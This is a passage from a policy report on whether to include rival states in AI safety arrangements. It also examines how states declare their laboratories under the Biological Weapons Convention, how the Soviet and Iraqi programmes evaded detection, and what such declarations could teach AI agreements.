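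Governments can also reduce the risk by working separately towards the same goals. Bucknall and colleagues call this coordination, as opposed to collaboration, in which the parties work jointly. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) recommends a similar-sounding approach, "AI safety in parallel", and calls it "modest and pragmatic but vital".

The ratings might look worse for Russia, Iran and North Korea. A technique for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model could be especially useful to a state that cannot train a strong model but can download one. Sanctions are another obstacle. American researchers have to check foreign partners against sanctions lists and export controls, and technical help that they can legally give a Chinese university may be illegal to give an Iranian one.

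### Open states, closed states and unequal compliance

Suppose the United States and China promised not to train models above a certain size, and neither allowed inspections. The American government would find it hard to cheat, while the Chinese government could decide each year whether to keep its word. An American company that broke the limit would have to keep its staff quiet, and some of them would probably talk to journalists or Congress. If Congress had put the limit into law, a court could order the company to stop. In China, the Communist Party controls the courts and the press, and an engineer who exposed a secret state project could expect prison.

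The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, an article the American free-market think tank published before the May 2026 summit, warns that if cheating is hard to detect, an agreement constrains the party that honours it while the party that defects "gains a distinct edge". McGuire argues that any AI safety agreement with China would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to abide by it. Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, advised American officials to doubt that unenforceable or unverifiable guardrails would "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior".

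One of R Street's two historical examples is weaker than it looks. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. R Street argues that when Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934, the others had spent years organising their navies around limits Japan no longer accepted. But for much of the period the United States did not build all the warships the naval treaties allowed, because Congress would not pay for them, though the treaty may have encouraged that thrift. The example is also weak evidence about secret cheating, because battleships were easy to count and Japan left publicly, with the two years' notice the treaty required giving the others time to respond.

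The strongest reply to the unequal-compliance argument is that open states can also break their promises when their governments change. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. An official in Tehran or Beijing could reasonably conclude that an American promise lasts until the next election. Courts and journalists may expose a secret breach, but they cannot stop a president from openly withdrawing. Each side therefore has some reason to think the other is less firmly bound.

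Whether a closed state keeps its promises also depends on what it has promised. *The Trump–Xi Summit* (Harding and Smith, 2026), another Heritage paper, reviewed what China had done since Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. It found that China had generally carried out steps that were easy to verify, such as suspending certain rules and buying American soybeans. China had done worse on restricting the chemicals used to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. It made arrests and closed websites, but enforced its rules only in bursts. Harding and Smith want a tougher policy towards China, so it deserves weight that they acknowledge it kept some promises.

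Even the easy promises ran into trouble. By September, Harding reported doubts about the farm purchases that China had agreed to in May, because soybean buying had picked up only in the previous few weeks. Anyone could see that shortfall, and the United States could respond to it. If a government promised not to run a secret training project, outsiders would have much less evidence for checking whether it had kept its word.

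Unequal compliance is therefore a good reason to reject some agreements, but not all of them. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Enforcement would be difficult, since no court can order both governments to stop. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes something less ambitious, and objects that McGuire treats the dialogue "as if it were a negotiation aiming for a mutual commitment". If neither country agrees to limit its AI development, China can't gain an edge by cheating. R Street also accepts a crisis channel like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

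### Cover for a violator

A treaty may also help a violator by making others less suspicious of it. R Street's other example is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history "behind the shield of a treaty". The article argues that the countries that kept their promises did not expect the betrayal.

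The Soviet programme was a serious breach, but R Street probably overstates how much the treaty harmed the United States. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons, so its restraint did not depend on trusting Moscow. If the treaty did harm, it was by making Western governments less watchful or less prepared. Governments can guard against that by continuing to fund intelligence and defence after they sign.

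The danger of false comfort could be greater with AI. R Street argues that nobody can tell a compliant AI research programme from one that violates a treaty, and that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage. This is too pessimistic about the training of large models, which outsiders can partly measure. It is much closer to the truth for research into better algorithms, or for a finished model run in secret.

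Writing about Iran, Harding advised the United States to require verifiable changes in China's conduct instead of treating "additional Chinese assurances as evidence of cooperation". The same advice would help here. A government can follow it and still sign an agreement, as long as its intelligence agencies and laboratories don't treat the signature as evidence of compliance. Politicians may find this difficult after they have held a ceremony and told voters that the world is safer.

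### Weaker terms

Adding members can also weaken an arrangement's rules. Harding gives an example from 2026, when the finance ministers of the G20, a group of large economies, failed to agree on a joint statement. China alone opposed a call to eliminate "non-market policies" and any mention of critical minerals. China could likewise block decisions in an AI safety forum that needed its agreement.

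Even when members agree, one of them may shape the text to suit its own companies. Bucknall and colleagues describe how this can happen with technical standards. World Trade Organization rules require countries to use international standards in place of domestic ones. China can therefore make foreign companies follow standards that Chinese participants largely pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. A common standard for AI safety could in theory become a trade barrier too. But Bucknall and colleagues say that such misuse by Chinese participants is the exception, and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

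The G20 dispute is also a slightly unfair test, because the ministers were asking China to endorse criticism of its own trade policies, which few governments would do. States that aren't hostile can be obstructive too. Leaving China out would not have won American support for the Paris statement or the UN's scientific panel. The dilution argument is strongest when a state has little to contribute and can still hold up everyone else, which describes Iran much better than China on limits for frontier training.

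### A seat as a reward

Sanctions are supposed to penalize bad conduct, and an invitation to an international forum can look like a reward. Harding made a similar argument about Americans held in China, warning that concessions for their release "could incentivize further detainments or malign actions by Beijing". Harding and Smith wrote that China "should not be rewarded" with better chips after Chinese companies had smuggled chips and copied American models.

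John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, took a harder line in a letter to Trump before Xi's visit in September, according to The Straits Times' *Republican China committee chair urges tough Trump line with Xi* (2026). Responding to reports that Chinese entities had helped Iran target American troops, he wrote that enabling Iran in this way was "tantamount to an act of war" and should have severe consequences. He also wanted stronger efforts to keep American AI technology out of China. Trump had already dismissed one such report, saying that the two countries spied on each other, and the AI dialogue took place the following week.

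Harding, Smith and Moolenaar argued against giving China concessions, not against giving it a seat in a safety forum. Offering a seat gives up much less than shipping chips, but the seat is still worth something to the recipient. McGuire says China had long sought an AI dialogue. North Korea, which has few diplomatic partners, might value the recognition more than any safety measure that came with it.

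The best reply is that governments have often punished a rival while negotiating with it about weapons. In February 2021 the United States extended New START, its nuclear arms treaty with Russia, because limits on Russian warheads were useful to Americans. It already had sanctions on Russia at the time over Ukraine and other disputes. Exclusion also has a weak record as a punishment. The other members of the G8, a group of major industrial powers, suspended Russia in 2014 for annexing Crimea, but Russia kept Crimea.

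This reply holds only if the forum does something useful. Russia's participation in a working incident channel could protect other countries, but inviting it to a summit that produces a vague declaration would give it a diplomatic success without making anyone safer. Sanctioning governments can reduce that reward by holding narrow technical meetings without leaders, photographs or promises to lift unrelated sanctions.

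### Starting with like-minded states

The main alternative to inviting hostile states is a club. A few governments that already trust each other would agree on rules, such as how companies must protect model weights, which tests a model must pass before release and which incidents to report. Other states would have to accept these rules to join, and could not weaken them during the first negotiation because they would not be there. Members might also get benefits that outsiders did not, such as chips or the results of each other's tests.

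The network of AI safety institutes did a modest version of this in 2024. The American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release, and the wider network ran a pilot exercise with testing software from Britain and Singapore. Bucknall and colleagues consider joint testing and shared infrastructure riskier between rivals, so a club of allies can do work that an inclusive forum probably should not. Governments could do both, testing models with allies while agreeing on incident reports with China.

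The strongest pressure on outsiders would be to restrict their access to chips. The United States already does this to China without a safety club. When the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules in November 2026, Moolenaar said that America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He had earlier proposed selling China chips only slightly better than those it could make in quantity, and limiting its total AI computing power to 10% of the American level. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (2025) gives the aim as "enduring U.S. AI dominance".

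A safety club gives outsiders a reason to change by setting conditions for membership. Chip controls give China no such reason if their aim is permanent dominance, because nothing it did about safety would get it the chips.

Friendly states might also have doubts about joining. In a letter to the commerce secretary about a chip deal with the United Arab Emirates, the House Select Committee on China argued that a longer American lead would make it easier to impose safeguards. It also did not want partners to become "independent centers of frontier AI development". A rich Gulf state might accept that limit in return for chips, but it would be joining as a customer, with little say over the rules.

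A club works best when the states outside it are weak, but China is not weak in frontier training. Amodei acknowledged this in September 2026, when he called for a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" and said it would require China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. Thorbecke reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026) that a state-linked Chinese commentary account had already warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise.

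China can also compete with a club to attract members. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing courting other countries with open-source AI. A government that can download a good Chinese model for free has less reason to accept strict conditions in return for an American one.

McGuire proposes weakening China before negotiating seriously. By McGuire's figures, China will produce about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, and closing the gaps in export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire argues that China would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would be more likely to comply with a deal for fear of detection and reprisal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also favours pressure, but expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently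 in second place. Salib would threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual deal.

Cold War history gives Salib's view somewhat more support. The Soviet Union agreed to a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, when it was far behind the United States, but it did not agree to cap its long-range missiles until 1972, after an enormous build-up had brought it roughly level. China may not need as long to catch up. Harding cites analysts who give the United States only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If they are right, the threat to withhold chips will lose much of its force at about the time McGuire's strategy is supposed to bring China into negotiations.

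## What do states declare under the Biological Weapons Convention, and how many do so?

Most critics of AI agreements with China object to promises that nobody can check. Since 1987, the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) have tried to make such promises easier to believe by sending each other yearly reports about their own laboratories and related work. These reports are known as confidence-building measures, and diplomats call one country's report for one year a return.

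### How the system grew

The parties agreed to exchange the reports in 1986, at the second of the treaty's review conferences, which are held about every five years. The aim was to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), representatives of 39 countries met in Geneva in spring 1987 to design the forms. They set a deadline of 15 April each year for information about the previous calendar year. The first exchange, due in October 1987, drew 17 submissions.

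In 1991 the parties added several subjects to the forms, along with a cover sheet on which a government can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare". In 2011 they made small revisions and dropped Form D, which dealt with contacts between scientists. They have not changed the forms since, so the current set is mostly the one from 1991.

| Form | Introduced | What a government declares |
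|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | 1986 | Laboratories with very high safety standards for handling dangerous organisms |
| A, part 2 | 1991 | Research programmes for defence against biological weapons |
| B | 1986 | Outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern |
| C | 1986 | How it encourages scientists to publish relevant research |
| E | 1991 | Laws, regulations and other measures |
| F | 1991 | Past research programmes, whether for attack or defence |
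| G | 1991 | Factories that make vaccines for people |

Form F is the most awkward of these, because a government that answers honestly may have to admit that it once had a weapons programme.

For the first twenty years, UN officials compiled the returns they received into a document, typically more than 1,000 pages long, in a mixture of six languages. They sent printed copies to diplomats in New York and Geneva, but had no explicit authority to remind governments that had not filed. In 2006 the parties created the Implementation Support Unit, the treaty's small Geneva office, to send reminders, collect returns and run a secure website. Every party can read all the returns on the site, but the public can read only those that governments have agreed to publish. The UN disarmament office's web page *CBM Report Submissions* (UNODA, 2026) makes these available by country.

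### Is filing a duty?

The treaty does not mention the returns. The 1986 conference declared that the parties "are to implement" them "on the basis of mutual co-operation", and later conferences have urged or called on all parties to take part. Governments still disagree about whether this obliges them to submit returns.

The diplomats and experts interviewed for *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) disagreed about whether states must file the returns. Some argued that the parties agreed to the returns by consensus at a review conference, just as they agree on each country's financial contribution, so both decisions have the same standing. Others considered filing voluntary because no legal text requires it. In August 2025, at a meeting of the parties' working group on strengthening the convention, Algeria also called the measures "voluntary and non-verifiable",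 though it said it made filing every year a priority.

Several delegations at that meeting wanted to end the dispute by making the returns mandatory, according to CBW Events' independent report *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). But several people interviewed by Shearer and colleagues would accept a legal duty only as part of a wider package that included verification, which is much harder to agree on.

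The dispute over whether filing is compulsory allows a government that files nothing to say it was never obliged to. It also makes it hard for others to tell whether that government is hiding something or is short of staff. If filing were clearly compulsory, other governments could raise a missing return as a breach.

### How many file

| Year | Returns |
|---|---|
| 1987 | 17 |
| 1996 | 52 |
| 2003 | 35 |
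| 2016 | 83 |
| 2021 | 92 |
| 2023 | 106 |
| 2024 | 113 |
| 2025, to mid-August | 101 |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 |

Until 2021, fewer than half of the parties submitted returns each year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives the figures for 2023, 2024 and mid-August 2025, when the treaty had 189 parties. The September count comes from the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference on the Middle East. The unit expected another record number of returns in 2025.

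The number of states filing declarations fell in the late 1990s, while the parties were negotiating a protocol that would have required fuller declarations. Governments may have seen little point in improving a voluntary system they expected to replace, though this is only a guess.

Training helps explain the recent growth. Daniel Feakes, the head of the support unit, told the August 2025 meeting that the unit had held 55 training events since 2022, for 1,888 people from 145 parties. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35. Feakes also warned that voluntary donations had largely paid for this work and that the gains could reverse without them, according to the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), an automatic transcript.

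A country's first return takes the most effort, because officials have to find out which laboratories and ministries hold the information. After that, they can update the previous year's forms. Shearer and colleagues calculated that 88 of the 128 parties that first filed in 2020 or earlier went on to file in at least half of the following years. Bhutan told the meeting that small countries lacked technical capacity more than political will. The rising total therefore mainly shows that more small governments have learned to fill in the forms, and is poor evidence that suspicious rivals have become more open with each other.

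### China, Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia was one of only nine countries that filed declarations every year from 1987 to 2021, counting the Soviet returns before 1992. The other eight were all Western. In August 2025 Russia told the working group that it was still filing annually and that it volunteered information the forms did not require. It also wants governments to declare factories that make animal vaccines and military biological work that they carry out in other countries. Some of Shearer and colleagues' interviewees thought this proposal was politically motivated. Russia was still pressing for it a year later, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

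China joined the convention in 1984 and has filed a return every year since 1989. *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the main contents of these returns. The list covers the subject of every current form except Form F, which is on past programmes. According to an American government report quoted by The Washington Times (2022), China began an offensive programme in the 1950s and had never disclosed it in its returns.

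Iran first filed in 1998 and had sent eleven returns by 2021. It filed every year from 2006 to 2011, only once in the next nine years, and more often since. By September 2025 Iran had already sent that year's return, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit counted it among the states that had filed in at least three of the past five years. Iran says it values the returns but insists, as many other countries do, that they cannot replace legally binding verification.

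North Korea filed once, in 1990, and sent nothing in the 31 years that followed.

The unit's historical table shows whether each country filed a return, but not whether the country made it public. As of August 2025, governments had limited access to about 65% of that year's returns to other parties to the convention. Journalists and outside researchers cannot read these returns, but hostile governments that are parties can. American officials can read whatever Russia and China file, and Russian and Chinese officials can read the American returns.

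Two of the four states file as reliably as America's closest allies, a third has become more regular, and the fourth ignores the system. Filing does not depend on friendly relations. It also takes a large state very little effort, and a government can file on time every year and still lie in its declarations.

### What the people who use the returns think of them

Shearer and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States interviewed 53 people from 24 countries between May 2023 and January 2024 to find out why the returns had done so little to build confidence. Of these people, 38 worked on or with national delegations and 15 were independent experts. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and notes with 73 topic codes, then focused on topics that came up in at least ten interviews or divided delegates from independent experts, along with a few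 chosen in advance.

This method can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is among governments. About half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered, most of the delegations that took part were from states that file regularly, and none of the participants named in the study represented China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Most interviewees take the returns seriously, which makes their criticisms harder to dismiss.

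Many interviewees doubted that the returns were complete and accurate. They thought governments were unlikely to report anything incriminating or not already available elsewhere. But some errors are innocent, because officials in different countries disagree about what counts as biodefence, key terms change meaning in translation, and a small staff can overlook a laboratory. Governments have no regular procedure for asking one another about discrepancies, so they often cannot tell a lie from a mistake. The convention allows formal consultations, but interviewees thought these might seem too confrontational for a question about a return.

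The forms also miss a good deal. Form A concentrates on laboratories with the highest level of containment, but scientists do much of the work on dangerous organisms in laboratories with lower containment. Modern methods need less space and fewer people, so a laboratory's size is a weaker guide to what it can do. Some of what the forms do cover, such as outbreaks and scientific papers, now appears online long before the returns do.

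Another complaint was that few returns are public. Shearer and colleagues counted returns from 104 countries for 2023, of which only 31 were public. Several interviewees suspected that some governments had chosen to restrict their returns years ago and never reconsidered. Many of these governments publish similar or more sensitive details in reports to other international bodies.

The most basic problem is that hardly anyone reads the returns. The support unit can count them but lacks the mandate and staff to analyse them. Governments that do their own analysis tend to examine only a few countries' returns, such as those of neighbours or suspected violators. One interviewee recalled an estimate that human translation of the returns would cost about $1 million a year, nearly half of the convention's annual budget. The website has offered machine translation since 2024, but at launch it worked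 only on public returns.

At a workshop in late 2024, the support unit asked the national officials responsible for the returns whether they looked at other countries' reports. Of the about 60 who answered, 29% never did, 30% hardly ever did, 34% sometimes did and 7% did so regularly. Intelligence analysts in a few capitals may read the reports more closely, but most countries seem to send in a report each year and read few or none of the hundred others they receive.

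### More returns or fuller ones

Shorter forms would probably bring in more returns, though each would contain less information. Longer forms would help analysts but might discourage countries that already struggle with the current ones. In the same survey, a third of the officials said preparing a return took more than two weeks. Many also have to write overlapping reports for the UN Security Council and the World Health Organization. At the August 2025 meeting, Britain suggested a compromise that would simplify the cover sheet but expand the forms on laboratories, laws and vaccine factories.

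Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach for countries new to the system, in which a government files whatever it has and adds more in later years. BWPP (2023), a network of civil society groups that follows the treaty, gave the example of a country that files only its summary of laws in the first year and adds other forms in the second and third. In August 2025, delegations broadly encouraged this approach but wanted full returns to remain the goal.

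Submitting a partial return is sensible for a country with a few public health laboratories. But governments will start with the information that is easiest to give, and a list of published laws reveals almost nothing about whether a country is making weapons. A partial return also counts the same as a full one in the yearly total, so the total could keep rising without other states learning much more. A state that others suspect of cheating should not get credit for a return that lists its laws but omits its biodefence programme.

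### What an unchecked declaration can still do

Feakes reminded the delegations that the returns are not a substitute for verification and were not designed to judge compliance. They can still be useful in more modest ways.

To fill in the forms, a government has to find out what its own laboratories are doing, and its health, agriculture and defence ministries may rarely talk to each other about biological weapons. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that preparing a return had helped them understand their own research and notice gaps in their laws. A country can benefit in this way even if no other country reads its return, but only if its officials can get answers. Feakes said that in many countries the person responsible has no legal authority to demand information from other institutions.

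A series of returns also gives other governments a baseline. If a country lists the same three laboratories for ten years and a satellite then photographs a fourth, its neighbours can ask about the new one. Belarus raised a similar question in August 2025 about a new biotechnology park near its border with Lithuania, where it expected laboratories to work with airborne pathogens. It wanted Lithuania to provide information about the park through the confidence-building measures. Its concern may have been sincere or meant to embarrass Lithuania, which is a member of NATO. In either case, Lithuania could answer routinely by submitting a full return.

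Finally, a false declaration leaves a written record that other governments can compare with the evidence if a defector or a leaked document later reveals an undeclared programme. This works only when the question was clear. The present forms are loose enough that a government caught leaving out a laboratory can claim it understood "biodefence" differently.

### Lessons for declarations about AI

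Governments could exchange similar declarations about AI, covering large data centres, major training runs, safety rules and serious incidents. Most of this information would come from private companies, so a government that promised to report it would first need a law requiring them to provide it. Without such a law, it could declare only what the companies chose to disclose.

The parties to an AI arrangement would also need someone to read the returns. They could fund a small staff, from a shared budget rather than donations, to translate the returns, note changes from the previous year and send polite questions about anything unclear. Rivals would probably disagree about what other sources the staff could use. When delegations discussed letting the BWC support unit compile information about the returns, Iran objected to any use of open sources. One answer is to restrict the staff to what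 governments have filed, and leave comparisons with satellite images or chip sales to national analysts and outside researchers.

Outside researchers can help only if they can see the returns. Belgium and the United States each filed both a public and a restricted BWC return for 2023, and AI declarations could follow the same pattern. The public version might list data centres by region and approximate size, along with the safety tests that the law requires. The restricted version could add details that would help a thief if published. Rival governments would also receive the restricted version, so it should leave out anything a government needs to hide from them.

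The most useful questions would be about things that outsiders can partly measure. The United States and China could each compare the other's declaration of data centres and their power supply with its own satellite images, so a false entry would carry some risk of exposure. A description of how each country encourages responsible research would be hard to use, much like Form C.

The choice between more returns and fuller ones also looks different for AI. On large training runs, two detailed returns from the United States and China would be more useful than a hundred sparse ones. Declarations about how suppliers screen DNA orders would need to come from many more countries, so a short form, phased in gradually, makes sense. In both cases, the text should explicitly require each participant to file by a fixed date, even if it has nothing to declare, so that a missing return is clearly a failure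 to comply.

An AI declaration form would also go out of date much faster than the BWC's. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year. If that is right, a size limit for reporting training runs would miss important ones within a year or two. The BWC's parties must agree by consensus to change their forms, which is partly why the forms still resemble those of 1991. For AI, governments could agree at the outset that the reporting limit will fall every year unless they all vote to keep it, so that no single state could block the change.

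## Did the declarations expose or restrain violators?

The Soviet Union filed declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) from 1987 until it broke up in 1991, while running the largest biological weapons programme in the world. Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it, was also building biological weapons in the late 1980s. The declarations exposed neither programme, and there is little sign that they slowed the Soviet one.

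### The Soviet programme

The Soviet military had worked on biological weapons since the late 1920s. After signing the treaty in 1972, the Soviet leadership expanded the work. Within two years it set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines, and did make some. Much of its research was for the Defence Ministry. Other ministries and the Academy of Sciences also ran parts of the programme. Estimates of the workforce in the late 1980s run to around 60,000 people, many of whom knew only their own part.

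The first strong clue came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. American intelligence suspected a military laboratory there, and in March 1980 the United States asked Moscow to explain. Soviet officials answered that people had eaten meat from infected animals. People can catch anthrax that way, and some prominent Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the explanation plausible.

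Meselson could not lead a team to the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The researchers worked out where the victims had been on a single day in early April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory, and livestock had died further along the same line. In 1994, fifteen years after the outbreak, the team concluded in *Science* that the spores had escaped from the laboratory.

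In January 1984, three years before the first exchange of declarations, the United States formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. In its later declarations, the Soviet Union listed laboratories but did not admit to any weapons work.

People who left the programme revealed its size. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. Western analysts had suspected a military programme but had not understood how much of it was inside institutes that looked civilian. American and British leaders raised the matter privately with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, and in January 1991 Soviet officials let a joint team visit four Biopreparat sites. The hosts had moved equipment and kept some rooms closed, but the visitors still left convinced that the programme was offensive.

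Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, helped manage that deception. He moved to the United States in 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He later wrote that, despite years of American declarations and denials, he had assumed the Americans were cheating too until he toured American sites on a return visit in December 1991.

In April 1992 President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the existence of the Soviet programme and banned any further work. The next month he said that military activity had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Russia then used the new form on past programmes to declare an offensive effort from 1946 to 1992. This was the biggest admission made through the declaration system, but Yeltsin had already admitted the programme existed, and the declaration described a much smaller programme than the defectors had.

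### The trilateral visits

In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open their non-military biological sites to one another's experts. Visits to military sites were to follow once the three governments had negotiated the rules. They made this agreement outside the BWC, which gave none of them a right to enter the others' sites.

American and British teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and early 1994, and Russian teams then visited three sites in the United States and one in Britain. The visits settled little. The Western experts found production capacity that seemed too large for the stated purpose, and their hosts would not discuss its history. The Russians made accusations of their own. For example, they were suspicious of an American drug company's factory on the site of a plant the US Army had built during the Second World War to make germ weapons.

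The visits to military sites never happened. Russia insisted on equal access to American and British military sites, the three governments could not agree on rules, and the process had lapsed by about 1996. Military secrecy stopped the process at the sites that mattered most, even though conditions had been unusually good: the Cold War was over, the Russian president had admitted the old programme, and Russia needed Western money. Russia's military biological institutes have stayed closed to outsiders ever since.

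### Iraq

Iraq is a weaker test of the treaty. It signed in 1972 but ratified only in 1991, after losing the Gulf War, so the treaty did not fully bind it while it was making weapons. The ceasefire terms required the declarations that Iraq falsified and also obliged it to admit inspectors from the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM).

In April 1991 Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons or related facilities. When the first biological inspectors arrived that August, Iraqi officials admitted only to a small military research programme. UNSCOM spent much of the next four years tracing Iraq's purchases through its foreign suppliers. It found that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. The inspectors also doubted Iraq's claim that a remote plant called Al Hakam made animal feed.

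In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for military use, but denied putting them into weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraqi officials quickly admitted filling weapons with the agents, and led the inspectors to a large collection of documents on Kamel's farm. UNSCOM supervised the destruction of Al Hakam in 1996.

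Iraq's false declarations helped expose it, because the inspectors could compare each version with suppliers' records and visit the sites. But UNSCOM was backed by severe economic sanctions and had powers that a government would accept only after a military defeat, and Iraq still held out for four years.

Suspicion of Iraq later led to a serious mistake. In 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories. The claim relied heavily on an Iraqi exile in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stocks of biological weapons and concluded that Iraq had given up the programme in the mid-1990s. Iraq had been telling the truth on this point, but few governments believed it because it had lied so often before.

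Routine inspection can also miss violations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an inspectorate, in 2013. Hidden chemical weapons later came to light there because the Assad regime fell. In May 2026 the new government announced that it had found weapons the regime had hidden from the inspectors, according to the Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from George Mason University's biodefence programme.

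### American findings on the four states

Every year the US government publishes its judgement of how well other countries keep their arms control promises. The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025), published in April, covers conduct in 2024. A "violation" means that the United States has determined that a state broke its obligations. A "compliance concern" means that there is reason to think a state may have done so, but the facts or the law are too uncertain for a determination.

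| State | American finding | American criticism of its returns | The state's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | In violation: "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" | "Nothing new to declare" on biodefence; misleading about the Soviet programme | Denies it, and calls its work defensive |
| North Korea | In violation: has a "national-level offensive" programme | One return, in 1990, with nothing to report | Denies having biological weapons |
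| Iran | Concern: "has not abandoned its intention" to do research for offensive purposes | Few and incomplete | Denies it, and calls its research peaceful |
| China | Concern about toxin research with possible military uses; too little information to judge whether it eliminated its past programme | Silent on its past programme and on marine toxins | Says it has always complied and never had such weapons |

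The 2021 edition made nearly the same finding on Russia, as quoted in a bill in the U.S. Congress. Public evidence strongly supports part of the finding, since Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet programme existed and no outsider has seen its military sites dismantled. There is less public evidence that Russia has a weapons programme now. The U.S. Department of State points to expensive renovation at a military virology institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that used to work on weapons, but a country might build the same laboratories for defence. Russian law makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme, so scientists who could clear this up risk prison if they speak.

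In February 2026 Britain, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands said that Russia had killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Toxins fall under both the biological and the chemical weapons treaties, and the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by the UK, Sweden, France, Germany and the Netherlands* (2026) accuses Russia of breaking both. Russian officials called the allegation Western propaganda, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *European allies say Navalny was poisoned by dart frog toxin* (2026).

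The five governments pursued the case only through the chemical treaty, a choice that the Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) examines. The practical advantage is that the chemical treaty has an organisation with inspectors and a network of laboratories, while the BWC has neither.

North Korea's denials are hard to test. In 2015, after a foreign analyst suggested that a new pesticide institute in Pyongyang could produce anthrax, the government invited the entire US Congress to visit, but nobody went. The US State Department bases its finding about North Korea on intelligence that it does not publish. It also notes that Russia and North Korea promised in a 2024 partnership treaty to cooperate in biology and AI.

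The finding on Iran is much weaker than its wording first suggests. American officials do not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep a weapons option open, and they admit that it is hard to tell permitted research there from prohibited research. Their record of Iran's declarations is also probably out of date. The department lists only two since 2011, in 2016 and 2021, but the BWC support unit's records show Iran filing more regularly of late. The department may have carried the sentence over from an older edition.

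The most telling evidence on China comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which it declared in 1997 that it had once had a small offensive chemical programme. By 2024 inspectors had made more than 500 visits and verified that China had dismantled the programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*. China's BWC returns admit to no past biological programme, though the United States believes it had one until at least the late 1980s. China may have had nothing to admit, but if the United States is right, China was more candid about its past under the chemical treaty, which has inspectors, than under the BWC.

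These judgements come from one government, which also finds itself compliant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019) notes that the 2018 edition assessed only Russia under the BWC and that the other country profiles were added a year later. The Arms Control Association reported that an edition on 2002 and 2003 also named Cuba and Syria as possessing or pursuing biological arms, but the 2025 edition has no BWC entry for either. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department’s Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticises the 2020 edition for offering little evidence, though much of that criticism concerns nuclear treaties.

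The judgements still deserve some weight. Intelligence agencies have sources that outsiders lack, and they were right to suspect the Soviet Union when some independent scientists accepted its explanation. The uneven findings are also mildly reassuring, because a government that wanted only to smear its rivals would be unlikely to have treated China more gently than North Korea.

The United States has recently made little use of its right to question these states. It held no discussions with Russia or Iran about BWC compliance in 2024.

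### Accusations against the United States

The United States has also left biodefence projects out of its returns. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed three secret ones. The Central Intelligence Agency had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, without live agents. A Pentagon agency had assembled a small production plant from ordinary commercial equipment, to see whether anyone would notice, and run it with a harmless microbe. Military intelligence planned to reproduce a modified anthrax strain that Russian scientists had reported making.

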